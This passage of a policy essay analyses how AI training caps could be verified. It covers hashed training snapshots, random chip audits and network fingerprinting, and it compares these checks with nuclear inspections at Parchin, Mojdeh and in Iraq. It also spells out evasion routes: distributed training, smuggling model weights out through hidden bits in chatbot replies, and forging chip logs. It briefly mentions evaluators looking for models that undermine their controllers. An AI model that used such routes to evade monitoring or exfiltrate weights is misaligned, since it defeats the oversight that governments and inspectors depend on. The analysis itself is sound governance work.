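|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 operations | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 operations | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column accounts for small sites having too little memory for the best size of model. At the top of the range, the developer pays $3.8 billion for a model that one large data center could match with about a fifth of the computation. These figures assume the developer can continue for up to two years.

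The larger results are also uncertain. The biggest published run with this kind of method used about 5 × 10^23 operations, and Rahman fitted the efficiency formulas to experiments with at most 16 copies of the model. But the two-site result needs little extrapolation and already exceeds the limit that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed for training.

Spreading computation across many sites makes other records more useful. The same work then takes more chips, which makes a complete chip registry harder to evade, and thousands of sites would probably need many more people who could reveal the operation. Rahman recommends combining a registry with whistleblower programs, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work, and expects monitoring internet traffic to help little.

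### From a snapshot to a later check

Apart from testimony, these outside records give inspectors little information about what a declared data center computed. Inspectors could learn this from snapshots of the model taken during training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal in which the developer regularly logs the model's weights and records which data it was training on. A verifier can later repeat parts of the run to check whether the log is consistent.

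An inspector who holds the hash of a model file can recognize the original without having seen it. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct a large file from its hash.

Suppose an operator declares a permitted 50-day run on 27,500 chips. Combining several of the published proposals, the check could work like this:

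1. Before training starts, the operator sends the inspector hashes of the code and the training data.
2. Every hour, the operator saves a snapshot of the full training state and sends its hash. The inspector stores the hash with the time of arrival.
3. Months later, the inspector picks an hour at random, for example the one between snapshots 412 and 413.
4. The operator delivers both snapshots, the code and that hour's data to a small data center that both sides trust. Computers there calculate the hashes and compare them with the stored ones.
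5. If they match, the computers load snapshot 412, repeat the hour of training and compare the result with snapshot 413.

The inspector stores 1,200 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 38 kilobytes. The operator has to keep about 17 petabytes of snapshots. Repeating one hour takes 27,500 chip-hours, so a trusted data center with 1,000 similar chips would need a little over a day.

With a sealed log, unlike an ordinary one, the operator cannot delete evidence without being noticed. If snapshot 412 is missing when the inspector asks for it, the operator has broken the agreement, whatever the snapshot contained. A forged replacement would have the wrong hash.

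But the check only confirms that the declared run took place as described. An operator could train a second model on other chips and send no hashes for it, so the inspector also needs evidence about the chips the operator claims were doing something else.

### Checking chips at random

One proposal would have the chips make their own logs. At random moments, a chip would record a hash of the weights in its memory and sign it with a secret key stored inside the chip, so that the operator could not forge an entry. Inspectors would pick some chips and ask the operator to match every entry to a declared job. Scher and Thiergart describe a version that could be added to existing chips. A secure processor next to the accelerator would record the hashes, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it.

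Inspectors would not have to check many chips. If the operator misused k chips and inspectors check a random fraction p of all the chips, the chance of checking at least one misused chip is about 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table applies this formula to a site with 550,000 chips, the size of Colossus 2, and a forbidden run of 33 million chip-hours.

| Chips misused | Length of the run | Chips to check for a 95 percent chance |
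|---|---|---|
| 27,500 | 50 days | 60 |
| 5,000 | 9 months | 330 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 years | 1,650 |
| 100 | 38 years | About 16,200 |

An operator can make detection harder by using fewer chips, but the run soon takes too long to be worth doing.

The numbers depend on strong assumptions. The inspectors must have a complete list of the chips, because a chip missing from it could never be selected. They must choose from the list themselves and recognize misuse whenever they see it. The log must also cover the 50-day run. If each chip had recorded only one random hour in the past year, that hour would fall within the run 14 percent of the time, and the inspectors would have to check about 440 chips instead of 60.

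### Recording everything that leaves the building

Inspectors could also monitor the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that sits between a data center and the outside world. The device hashes all the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator stores the data. The inspector can later demand the data behind any hash and have it checked in a secure facility. An operator who claims that the data center only ran a chatbot would have to show that the chatbot's model produces the recorded replies when given the recorded questions.

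If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. But a hidden model can be a much smaller share of the traffic. Under the paper's assumptions, a fully busy data center with 200,000 chips sends out about 80 gigabytes a second, or 2.5 million terabytes a year. The weights of a trillion-weight model take up two terabytes, less than a millionth of the year's traffic. If the operator disguised them as chatbot replies, 3,200 checks spread over the year would have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding a disguised reply. Inspectors would need almost four million checks for a 95 percent chance, which may be possible if computers can repeat short replies automatically.

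The operator could also hide data in traffic that looks genuine. The device replaces parts of each message that could carry a secret code and sends the messages on at fixed times, so that the operator cannot signal through delays. The device cannot remove all the variation in a language model's output, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. Across 200,000 busy chips, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out the two-terabyte model in less than five days. An operator who used faked hardware failures as a code could send only about 1,000 bits a day, so smuggling out the same model would take tens of millions of years.

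A possible solution is to make the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable, so that only one reply is correct. According to Cankaya and colleagues, DeepSeek has released software that does this with supposedly little loss of speed. But the device would still not detect a forbidden run whose results stayed in the building or left on a drive in somebody's pocket. To detect such runs, inspectors would need guards or cameras, and more taps on the cables between the chips.

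### Why this is more like a seal than a swipe

Nuclear inspectors rely on similar methods at declared sites. Wasil and colleagues point to the IAEA's seals, which have unique identifiers and show whether anyone has opened them. Cameras record what happens between visits. The host has to explain the specific gap left by a broken seal or a missing snapshot, though neither proves that someone stole uranium or trained a forbidden model.

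Swipe sampling needs no such preparation. Iran had never declared its uranium plant at Varamin, so nobody had installed a seal there, yet inspectors still found particles at the demolished site 16 years later. A sealed log covers only the chips the inspectors knew about and the period after they installed it, but it can record the date of a run, the number of chips and the data behind it, which a swipe cannot reveal.

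The log also depends on the host's continued cooperation. A state that leaves the agreement can stop the recording, and the operator can then refuse to hand over the snapshots. The inspector would have only the hashes, which cannot show what the snapshots contained.

### Objections, and how close the tools are

Companies and governments guard their models closely, and an inspector's device would give a spy a good place to eavesdrop. The designs above therefore give inspectors only hashes and test results. Cankaya and colleagues also split the light in the inspector's cable, so that the operator gets a copy of everything the inspector receives. But somebody still has to repeat parts of the run with the real weights and data. This requires computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

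An operator who extracts the secret key from a chip can sign any log. Most advanced chips also come from a few companies, and a rival state may not trust that the chips have no back door. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, each side supplies its own parts and watches the other's, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of recognizing code and data that an operator has designed to pass the replay check.

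In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that were supposed to detect and slow cryptocurrency mining. Wasil and colleagues cite these cards as the closest existing example of chips that detect forbidden work. Nvidia later accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model. Chips made for a treaty would need much stronger protection, because they would have to withstand tampering by states rather than hobbyists.

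Proponents largely accept the objection that the hardware is immature. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research, though they thought one version of the secure processor could be ready for existing chips in less than two years. In 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated the snapshot method as needing research and development. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their network device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but have so far tested it only in simulation. Scher and Thiergart respond to the delay by proposing physical access, such as chip counts and cameras, which they say can often replace technology, but a camera cannot show what a chip is computing.

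Seals and logs cannot help at a data center that inspectors do not know about. The usual response is to track the chips, and Rahman describes a proposal to check a chip's location by how quickly it responds to a signal from a server at a known location. Light travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond through optical fiber, so if the round trip takes less than five milliseconds, the chip must be less than 500 kilometers from the server. If thousands of chips stopped responding, inspectors would know that something was wrong. This would work only for chips with the right hardware, and many older chips without it would remain in use.

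### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, two American companies began letting outsiders watch some of their work as it happens, which could reduce the need to reconstruct it later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would receive access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff members have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can require them to remove some information from their reports but cannot veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

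This is a large change from the access METR had a few months earlier. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used the model remotely under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, all of which study AI models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the people or systems controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's safety tests.

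The argument for continuous presence also applies to inspections. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release, so they could not have caught incidents earlier in its development. An inspector who arrives after a training run has the same problem. An inspector in the building during the run may see the job on the scheduler before anyone can delete it, and can ask the engineers about it the same day.

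Assessors may not be able to tell the public everything they learn. METR wrote in its first report from inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR was still free to give its main conclusions and to tell readers that the removed evidence mattered. A foreign government would probably want more than that before it relied on such a report.

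The companies also chose these arrangements themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 that includes working with outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes that OpenAI did this without being forced to. Apollo Research itself warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programs may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

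Enforcing a cap on training would require accounting for every chip-hour. The projects that METR, Apollo and Transluce have described instead concern the behavior of models, the quality of safety tests and the speed of AI research. Visitors with employee-like access also might not learn of a project that the company kept from most of its employees, and a company planning a forbidden run could wait until a four-month or six-week visit was over.

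## What a clean-up tells those who are watching

Observers usually see a clean-up well before anyone takes a sample. Satellites recorded crews scraping the yard at Turquzabad three months before inspectors arrived, and no inspector has yet returned to the Iranian sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Governments in this position often treat the clean-up itself as evidence. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

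1. The host did the work to remove evidence.
2. An innocent host would not have done that.
3. So the host is probably guilty.

Either premise can fail. Even if both are true, the conclusion does not show whether the forbidden work is still going on.

### Parchin: sanitizing or renovation?

The dispute over Parchin is mainly about the first premise. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group headed by the former UN inspector David Albright, interpreted Iran's work there as sanitization. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, thought much of it was ordinary construction.

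Suspicion of a clean-up at Parchin predated the published pictures. According to a commentary on Common Dreams (2012), the first press report of a clean-up, on March 7, came from unnamed diplomats, and a prominent think tank had found no images to support it. The images followed in April. Open Briefing's *Recent nuclear-related developments at the Parchin military complex, Iran* lists what the Institute's pictures showed up to November 2012. In August 2013 the Institute pointed out new paving and wrote that many of the alterations looked like efforts to destroy evidence, according to UPI.

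Kelley gave his explanation of the 2012 works in January 2013 in *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. He returned to the subject in September 2015 in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?*, which also discusses the paving.

| Work | Why it looked like sanitizing | Kelley's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Water running from or near the suspected building, April to June 2012 | Crews could have been washing the inside | None in the January 2013 article |
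| Demolition nearby, May to June 2012 | Two buildings just to the north were gone | Iran demolished one small outbuilding, probably a garage in the way of a new road |
| Earth-moving over about 25 hectares, by July 2012 | Crews could have been removing contaminated soil | Construction work, since the ground just west of the building was almost untouched |
| Pink covers on two buildings, August 2012 | They could hide work from satellites | Styrofoam insulation under new roofs |
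| Paving, reported in August 2013 | It made sampling harder | Iran repaved only one side of the site |

Kelley (2015) also answered later claims. In *Cutting Through the Fog on ‘Possible Military Dimensions’ to Iran’s Nuclear Programme*, Kelley attributed supposed "activity" on two roofs in July 2015 to changes in sunlight and contrast. In another part of the series, Kelley showed eight images from 2015 with at most a few cars and no trucks or earth movers. Neither part identifies the analysts who made the claims or covers what crews did in 2012.

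Kelley's best point is that the ground to the west was left untouched, when a crew removing fallout from explosions should have worked all the way around the building. But his own advice weakens this point, because he wrote that inspectors should wipe indoor surfaces rather than sample soil. He also accepted that the refurbishment might include cleaning the inside. If the useful evidence was indoors, Iran had little reason to scrape the ground there.

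Kelley also doubted that the explosion chamber had ever existed. He estimated that it would have weighed about 200 tonnes and sat inside a 700-tonne block of reinforced concrete, and no published image showed trucks carrying that much debris away. Later that year, however, the IAEA reported that images supported the presence of a large cylinder there in 2000. Iran could have removed it before anyone was watching the building closely.

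Kelley (2013), in *Next Steps Forward for the IAEA and Iran*, expected cleaning and painting to make the inspectors' work harder but thought they could still find traces of uranium. He also thought there was little uranium to find. The two particles from 2015 are consistent with that view, but also with a clean-up that worked better than he expected.

Iran probably wanted to remove something from inside the building, given the water, the rebuilt walls and roof, and a cover story that the IAEA's evidence did not support. The purpose of the earthworks is much less clear.

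That still leaves the second premise. Parchin makes conventional munitions, so Iran could have been hiding military work unrelated to nuclear weapons. Open Briefing found it hard to imagine an innocent reason for the clean-up, but considered that Iran might be bluffing about its progress or using the site as a decoy. Kelley suggested that Iran was testing how well the IAEA could interpret satellite images. A bluff or a test seems less likely than ordinary military secrecy, since either would have added to the suspicion behind the sanctions on Iran.

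### Clearing rubble after the strikes of June 2025

Innocent hosts also clean up after an air strike. Iran covered a bomb crater at Natanz with dirt within two days, according to RFE/RL's *New Satellite Images Show Damage And Clean Up At Iran's Nuclear Sites*. Covering the crater could hardly have hidden the enrichment there, because Iran had already declared it.

The evidence of sanitizing is stronger at Mojdeh, a campus in Tehran that housed the successor to the AMAD Plan. Israel bombed it twice in June 2025. The Institute's *Imagery Shows Sanitization Effort at the Attacked Mojdeh Site* compares images from July 3, when crews had started removing debris, and August 19. By August 19, crews had razed and cleared an applied physics building, its workshop, and a building that may have housed a group working on missiles and explosives. They had not started on a damaged security building or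 a destroyed warehouse. The Institute inferred from the speed of the work that Iran was probably removing evidence of nuclear weapons research. Landay reported that Iran's UN mission did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters.

Iran was slower to clear Isfahan, a declared site, where CSIS, a Washington think tank, found debris still blocking roads. This supports the Institute's reading, since inspectors had never been to Mojdeh. But Iran may have had other reasons to clear Mojdeh quickly. The site is in the capital, next to a university, where ruins are dangerous and in the way, and Iran might also have wanted to hide missile work.

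Analysts have looked for more specific signs of concealment. The Institute's *Taleghan 2 Pre and Post Strike Assessment* (2024) describes the aftermath of an earlier Israeli strike on a building at Parchin. Crews quickly built a makeshift structure over the ruins, sorted the debris into piles and put up screens that blocked the view from the ground. The Institute concluded that Iran was hiding the removal of sensitive equipment. That may well be right, but demolition crews also sort debris for scrap, and a military has reason to screen any work at its sites.

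Covers are especially hard to interpret. By early January 2026, Iran had built roofs over damaged buildings at Natanz and Isfahan. Experts quoted in CBS News' *Satellite photos show activity at Iran nuclear sites as tensions rise* (2026) said the roofs were probably meant to hide salvage work. In late January, the Isfahan roof had no walls on its visible side, according to the Institute's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026). Such a roof is enough to block a satellite's view, but an ordinary unfinished building would look the same.

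Taleghan 2 was under cover again in September 2026, this time for construction. A tarp hung over the facility while cranes and concrete mixers worked around it, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site*. Israel had bombed the facility again in March, so Iran had an obvious reason to hide the work from the air. In February, when Iran was burying the facility under soil, Albright wrote that it might become both unrecognizable and well protected from air strikes, as quoted in L'Orient Today's *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying sites amid US tensions*.

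Experts also disagree about how much Iran has removed. Joseph Rodgers of CSIS told Granados and Breeden (2026) that until recently most activity had looked like damage assessment and stabilization, and that he had seen no intensive effort to remove equipment. In October, Ynet interpreted debris clearing at another bombed complex as a step toward restoring it (*Satellite images reveal renewed activity at nuclear site Israel struck in Iran*, 2026).

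How a host handles the rubble would be a better test than how fast it clears it. An innocent host could easily set aside debris from each building and let inspectors take wipe samples. Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed nuclear facilities, but it has given reasons for that too. It told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The threat of attack is real, but Iran may also be using it as an excuse.

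### Iraq: when a secret clean-up was disarmament

In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons and missiles that it had hidden from UN inspectors. It began to admit this in 1992, but its records were too poor for inspectors to confirm how much it had destroyed. In January 2003, Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that Iraq had given no convincing evidence of destroying its anthrax. The United States and Britain invaded two months later, citing the threat from such weapons as their main reason.

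The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to look for Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, concluded that Iraq had given them up in 1991 and had no stockpiles, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004). The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear* adds that Saddam Hussein ended the nuclear program that year, and that investigators found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it.

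Governments had good reason to doubt Iraq's denials. At the end of May 1991 Hussein Kamil, who ran the nuclear program, ordered staff to collect all documents and equipment that revealed treaty violations, and they moved these from place to place. Managers told researchers to dispose of their laboratories. Kamil also ordered a senior scientist to keep at least one full set of the documents. Two scientists who had worked on enrichment kept papers and technology, apparently on their own initiative, because they expected the work to resume. In 1991 Iraq hid parts of its program and got rid of others, and an outside observer would have had trouble telling which it was doing.

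Documents could not settle what Iraq intended, either. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* reports no written plan to revive the weapons after sanctions. Saddam's lieutenants understood from his occasional remarks that he wanted to revive them. According to PBS (2004), Charles Duelfer, who led the investigation, said the work was particularly difficult because the regime had taken care to avoid written records. He had expected to find more weapons than he did.

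The war resulted partly from false intelligence, including an Iraqi defector's story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Kelley compares the allegations about Parchin to that story. Poor records also contributed, because without them Iraq could not prove its true claim that it no longer had the weapons. Its clean-up was good evidence that it had once had them but poor evidence that it still did. Iran's clean-ups from late 2003 present a similar problem because, according to the IAEA's information, the coordinated weapons program was ending at the time.

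### Two examples with invented numbers

How much a clean-up should raise suspicion depends on how often innocent hosts do the same thing. Bayes' rule puts this as a multiplication:

odds of guilt afterwards = odds of guilt before × (share of guilty hosts who do it ÷ share of innocent hosts who do it)

The rest of this section uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. The example has 1,000 suspected nuclear sites and 1,000 suspected data centers. In each group 200 hosts are guilty, so the probability of guilt before any clean-up, called the prior, is 20 percent.

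| | Demolition at a nuclear site | Deletion at a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty hosts who do it | 60% of 200 = 120 | 95% of 200 = 190 |
| Innocent hosts who do it | 5% of 800 = 40 | 80% of 800 = 640 |
| Chance that a host who does it is guilty | 120 ÷ 160 = 75% | 190 ÷ 830 = about 23% |

Guilty operators delete data more often than guilty hosts demolish buildings, but deletion is much weaker evidence because most innocent operators do it too. Demolition multiplies the odds of guilt by 12, and deletion by about 1.2. Five independent deletions would raise the probability of guilt only to about 37 percent, and if one company policy explains all five, they count as one deletion.

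The 75 percent result depends heavily on assuming that only 5 percent of innocent hosts demolish anything. If Kelley is right that observers often mistake renovation for sanitizing, that share should be higher. If it is 30 percent, the same demolition raises suspicion only to 33 percent. At a bombed site, perhaps 90 percent of guilty hosts and 70 percent of innocent ones would clear the rubble. Seeing a host clear it would then raise suspicion to about 24 percent, almost the same as for deletion.

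Keeping the data is more informative than deleting it. In the example, 10 guilty operators and 160 innocent ones keep everything, so a complete set of files lowers the probability of guilt from 20 percent to about 6 percent. Inspectors would need a way to confirm that the set was complete.

### When the samples come back clean

Suppose inspectors take samples at the 160 demolished sites, each of which now has a 75 percent chance of being guilty. Because crews have leveled the ground, the inspectors find uranium at only 20 percent of the guilty sites and at none of the innocent ones. The samples are clean at the other 96 guilty sites and at all 40 innocent ones, so a clean result lowers the probability of guilt only to 71 percent.

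If the inspectors could instead have wiped surfaces in intact buildings and found uranium at 90 percent of the guilty sites, only 12 guilty sites would have tested clean. A clean result would then have lowered the suspicion from the same 75 percent to 23 percent.

Demolition makes a host look guilty and also ruins the test that could have cleared it, which is why the clean soil samples from Lavizan-Shian did little to help Iran. An innocent host that needs to demolish a building under suspicion would do better to invite inspectors in first.

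A fruitless search of a data center is even weaker evidence of innocence. If operators have had time to delete the files, inspectors might find evidence at 5 percent of guilty sites. A search that finds nothing would then lower the estimated probability of guilt from 20 percent to about 19 percent.

### Why deletion is so hard to interpret

Removing topsoil from a suspected nuclear site is unusual, so analysts who see it in a satellite image will look for an explanation. Nobody outside a data center can see an engineer delete a file, and if inspectors learn of it later, the operator can cite a policy of deleting old logs, privacy rules or the need for storage space. A truck delivering replacement servers attracts no attention either.

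Outsiders will therefore usually see no clean-up to interpret. They will know only that one could have happened, which is true of every data center.

Governments could make deletion more suspicious by agreeing that operators must keep certain logs for several years and report hardware changes in advance. Most innocent operators would then stop deleting those logs. If 5 percent of innocent operators still lost them through accidents or carelessness, while 60 percent of guilty operators deleted them, a missing log would raise suspicion to 75 percent, as demolition does in the first example. Inspectors would still need the sealed records described earlier to notice that a log was missing.

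### Deciding whether to strike

Suppose a government considering an air strike thinks that bombing an innocent site would be three times as bad as leaving a guilty one alone. It should then strike only if the chance of guilt is above 75 percent. That chance only just reaches the threshold in the demolition example and falls far short of it in the deletion example.

A strike on a site that crews have emptied might not stop the violation, because the important equipment or material is probably somewhere else. Bombing a data center would destroy chips and might delay the next training run, but it would not destroy a copy of the weights in another country.

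A refused inspection is also weaker evidence if the host fears an attack. Suppose a host is thought 20 percent likely to be guilty, and 80 percent of guilty hosts refuse inspections. If only 10 percent of innocent hosts refuse in peacetime, a refusal raises the probability of guilt to 67 percent. If half of innocent hosts refuse because they think inspectors will help an enemy choose targets, it rises only to 29 percent. A government that threatens to bomb a site therefore learns less from being turned away. It also should not count a refusal and a clean-up as independent evidence, because a wish to protect ordinary military secrets could explain both.

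A strike may also end the inspections that could have answered the question. Inspectors planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 13, 2025, but Israel's attacks began that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The main argument for the campaign is the fact that it destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. But the IAEA had also lost track of the enriched uranium at the affected sites. By its estimate, Iran's stock just before the attacks included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent.

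An inspection that found nothing at a data center would barely change a government's suspicion, so the decision whether to strike would rest mostly on what the government already believed. An honest operator that had deleted its logs on schedule could be as unable to prove its innocence as Iraq was in 2003. Before using force, a government could ask for evidence that an innocent operator could still provide, such as a count of its chips, private interviews with its engineers and a monitored restart of its declared work. Refusing all of these would be more suspicious than a missing log, unless the operator had reason to think its answers would be used to pick targets.
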